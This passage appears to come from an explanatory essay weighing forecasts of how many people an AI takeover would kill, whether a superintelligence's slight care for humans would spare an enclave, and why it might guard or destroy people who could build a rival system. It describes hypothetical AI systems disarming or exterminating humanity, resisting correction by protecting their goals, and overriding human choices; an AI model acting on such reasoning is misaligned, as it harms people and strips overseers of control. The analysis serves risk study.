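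Levin gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that it leaves nobody alive or only a tiny remnant in something like a zoo. These figures include futures in which no takeover happens. If a takeover happens, Levin expects about 89% of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

The air crashes show that disasters can follow this pattern, but not how often an AI system would follow it. The argument about resistance is better. It implies that a system would have a strong reason to disarm people, but a reason to exterminate them only if disarming them is harder or less reliable. Greenblatt notes that political coups often kill few people, and that a system could build up its power gradually. His critics answer that coup leaders usually want a population to rule, whereas an AI system may have no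 use for one.

Levin thinks an enclave is unlikely to survive as an independent community after a takeover that kills most of humanity. Its best chance is that the system never takes over, or cares enough about people to avoid a war with them.

### From slight care to a small share

A commenter on the forum version of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* disputes that a system that cares slightly about people would therefore spend a small share of its resources on them. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, when both cost the same, buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, if saving the Earth meant giving up one galaxy in a billion, the share would be tiny, but a galaxy like ours contains a hundred billion stars, and a system that cares only slightly about people might prefer the stars.

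Two simple goals show the difference. Let *x* be the number of galaxies that the system uses for its main purpose and *y* the number that it gives up for people, out of a billion in all. Suppose it maximises

*x* + *wy*,

where *w* is how much it values a galaxy spent on people. If *w* is less than 1, it gives people nothing, however many galaxies it owns. Suppose instead that it maximises

(1 − *ε*) ln *x* + *ε* ln *y*.

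It then gives people a share *ε* of what it has. If *ε* is one billionth and the system has a billion galaxies, they get one. The logarithms make each additional galaxy worth less to the system than the one before.

The commenter thinks Greenblatt's argument needs diminishing returns of this kind, or some taste for variety, and that neither is likely in a system trained by reinforcement learning. Greenblatt denies assuming either. He means a kind of care that leads a system to accept small losses in the decisions it actually faces, and to keep accepting them after it discovers how large its resources are.

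Greenblatt concedes that this kind of care is impossible for a system that values only the final arrangement of matter. Such a system would see people only as the current users of some atoms. It might prefer a universe with people to the same universe without them, but still prefer to use their atoms for something else. Another commenter estimates that, near the limits of physics, the matter needed to support one person could do as much computation in a second as all of today's computers could do in three billion years.

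A system's goal can also cover how to treat agents that already exist. Greenblatt thinks that even people with fairly utilitarian views, who judge actions by the total good they produce, would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. A system with a similar scruple could leave humans alone even if it thought there were better uses for their atoms.

The scruple would also have to last. If a system had a 0.1% chance each year of losing it, an enclave would have only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that AI systems competent enough to keep their values from drifting would preserve even a minimal concern for humanity indefinitely. If so, a system's tendency to protect its goals, which makes a misaligned system hard to correct, would also help protect people.

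A system that respected existing agents might still interfere with them. One of Greenblatt's critics imagines a planet whose inhabitants want to turn themselves and their children into paperclips. Many humans would want to stop them by force. A superintelligence might likewise think it knew better than the people in an enclave.

Greenblatt considers a small preference of this kind reasonably likely to arise by default, since humans have one. A critic answers that humans are only one example, and that if developers had good reason to expect such respect from an AI system, they would already have solved most of the alignment problem. The two sides largely agree that sparing people would take few resources, but this doesn't settle their disagreement about what sort of goals training produces.

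### An enclave that could build a rival

A system that doesn't need an enclave's land or sunlight may still see what its members could build as a threat. Soares argues that people who have just made one superintelligence could make another, and that the second might threaten the first. He thinks it would be easier for the first to take people apart for materials than to keep watch on them all while they tried to evade it.

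The motive to prevent rivals could easily outweigh slight care for people. Suppose an enclave has a one in a million chance of building a rival that would deprive the system of a tenth of its resources. The expected loss is one ten-millionth of the system's resources, a hundred times what it would accept if it were willing to give up only a billionth of them for people.

Watching people could remove most of that risk. Carl Shulman, replying to Soares, argues that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with what people's own bodies need, and that the guards could also run the habitat. If each person had ten guards that used 100 watts apiece, guarding eight billion people would take 8 terawatts, which is 40% of the power humanity uses today but only about two parts in a hundred trillion of the Sun's output. People would therefore be in most danger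 soon after a takeover, when guarding them would still take a large share of the available power and a rival could do the most damage.

A small enclave takes much less power to guard. At the same rate, guarding a community of 1,000 people would take one megawatt, which a system could probably spare from the beginning. A community without computers or the means to make them might need even less watching. A Mars colony would need more, because it depends on advanced technology.

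The enclave would have to let the system check that it was harmless, which conflicts with hiding. A system that suspects a secret refuge can't tell whether the people inside are farming or building a competitor, so it has a reason to search even if it would have left farmers alone. Once it finds them, the safe option that takes the fewest resources may be to let them live under permanent guard.
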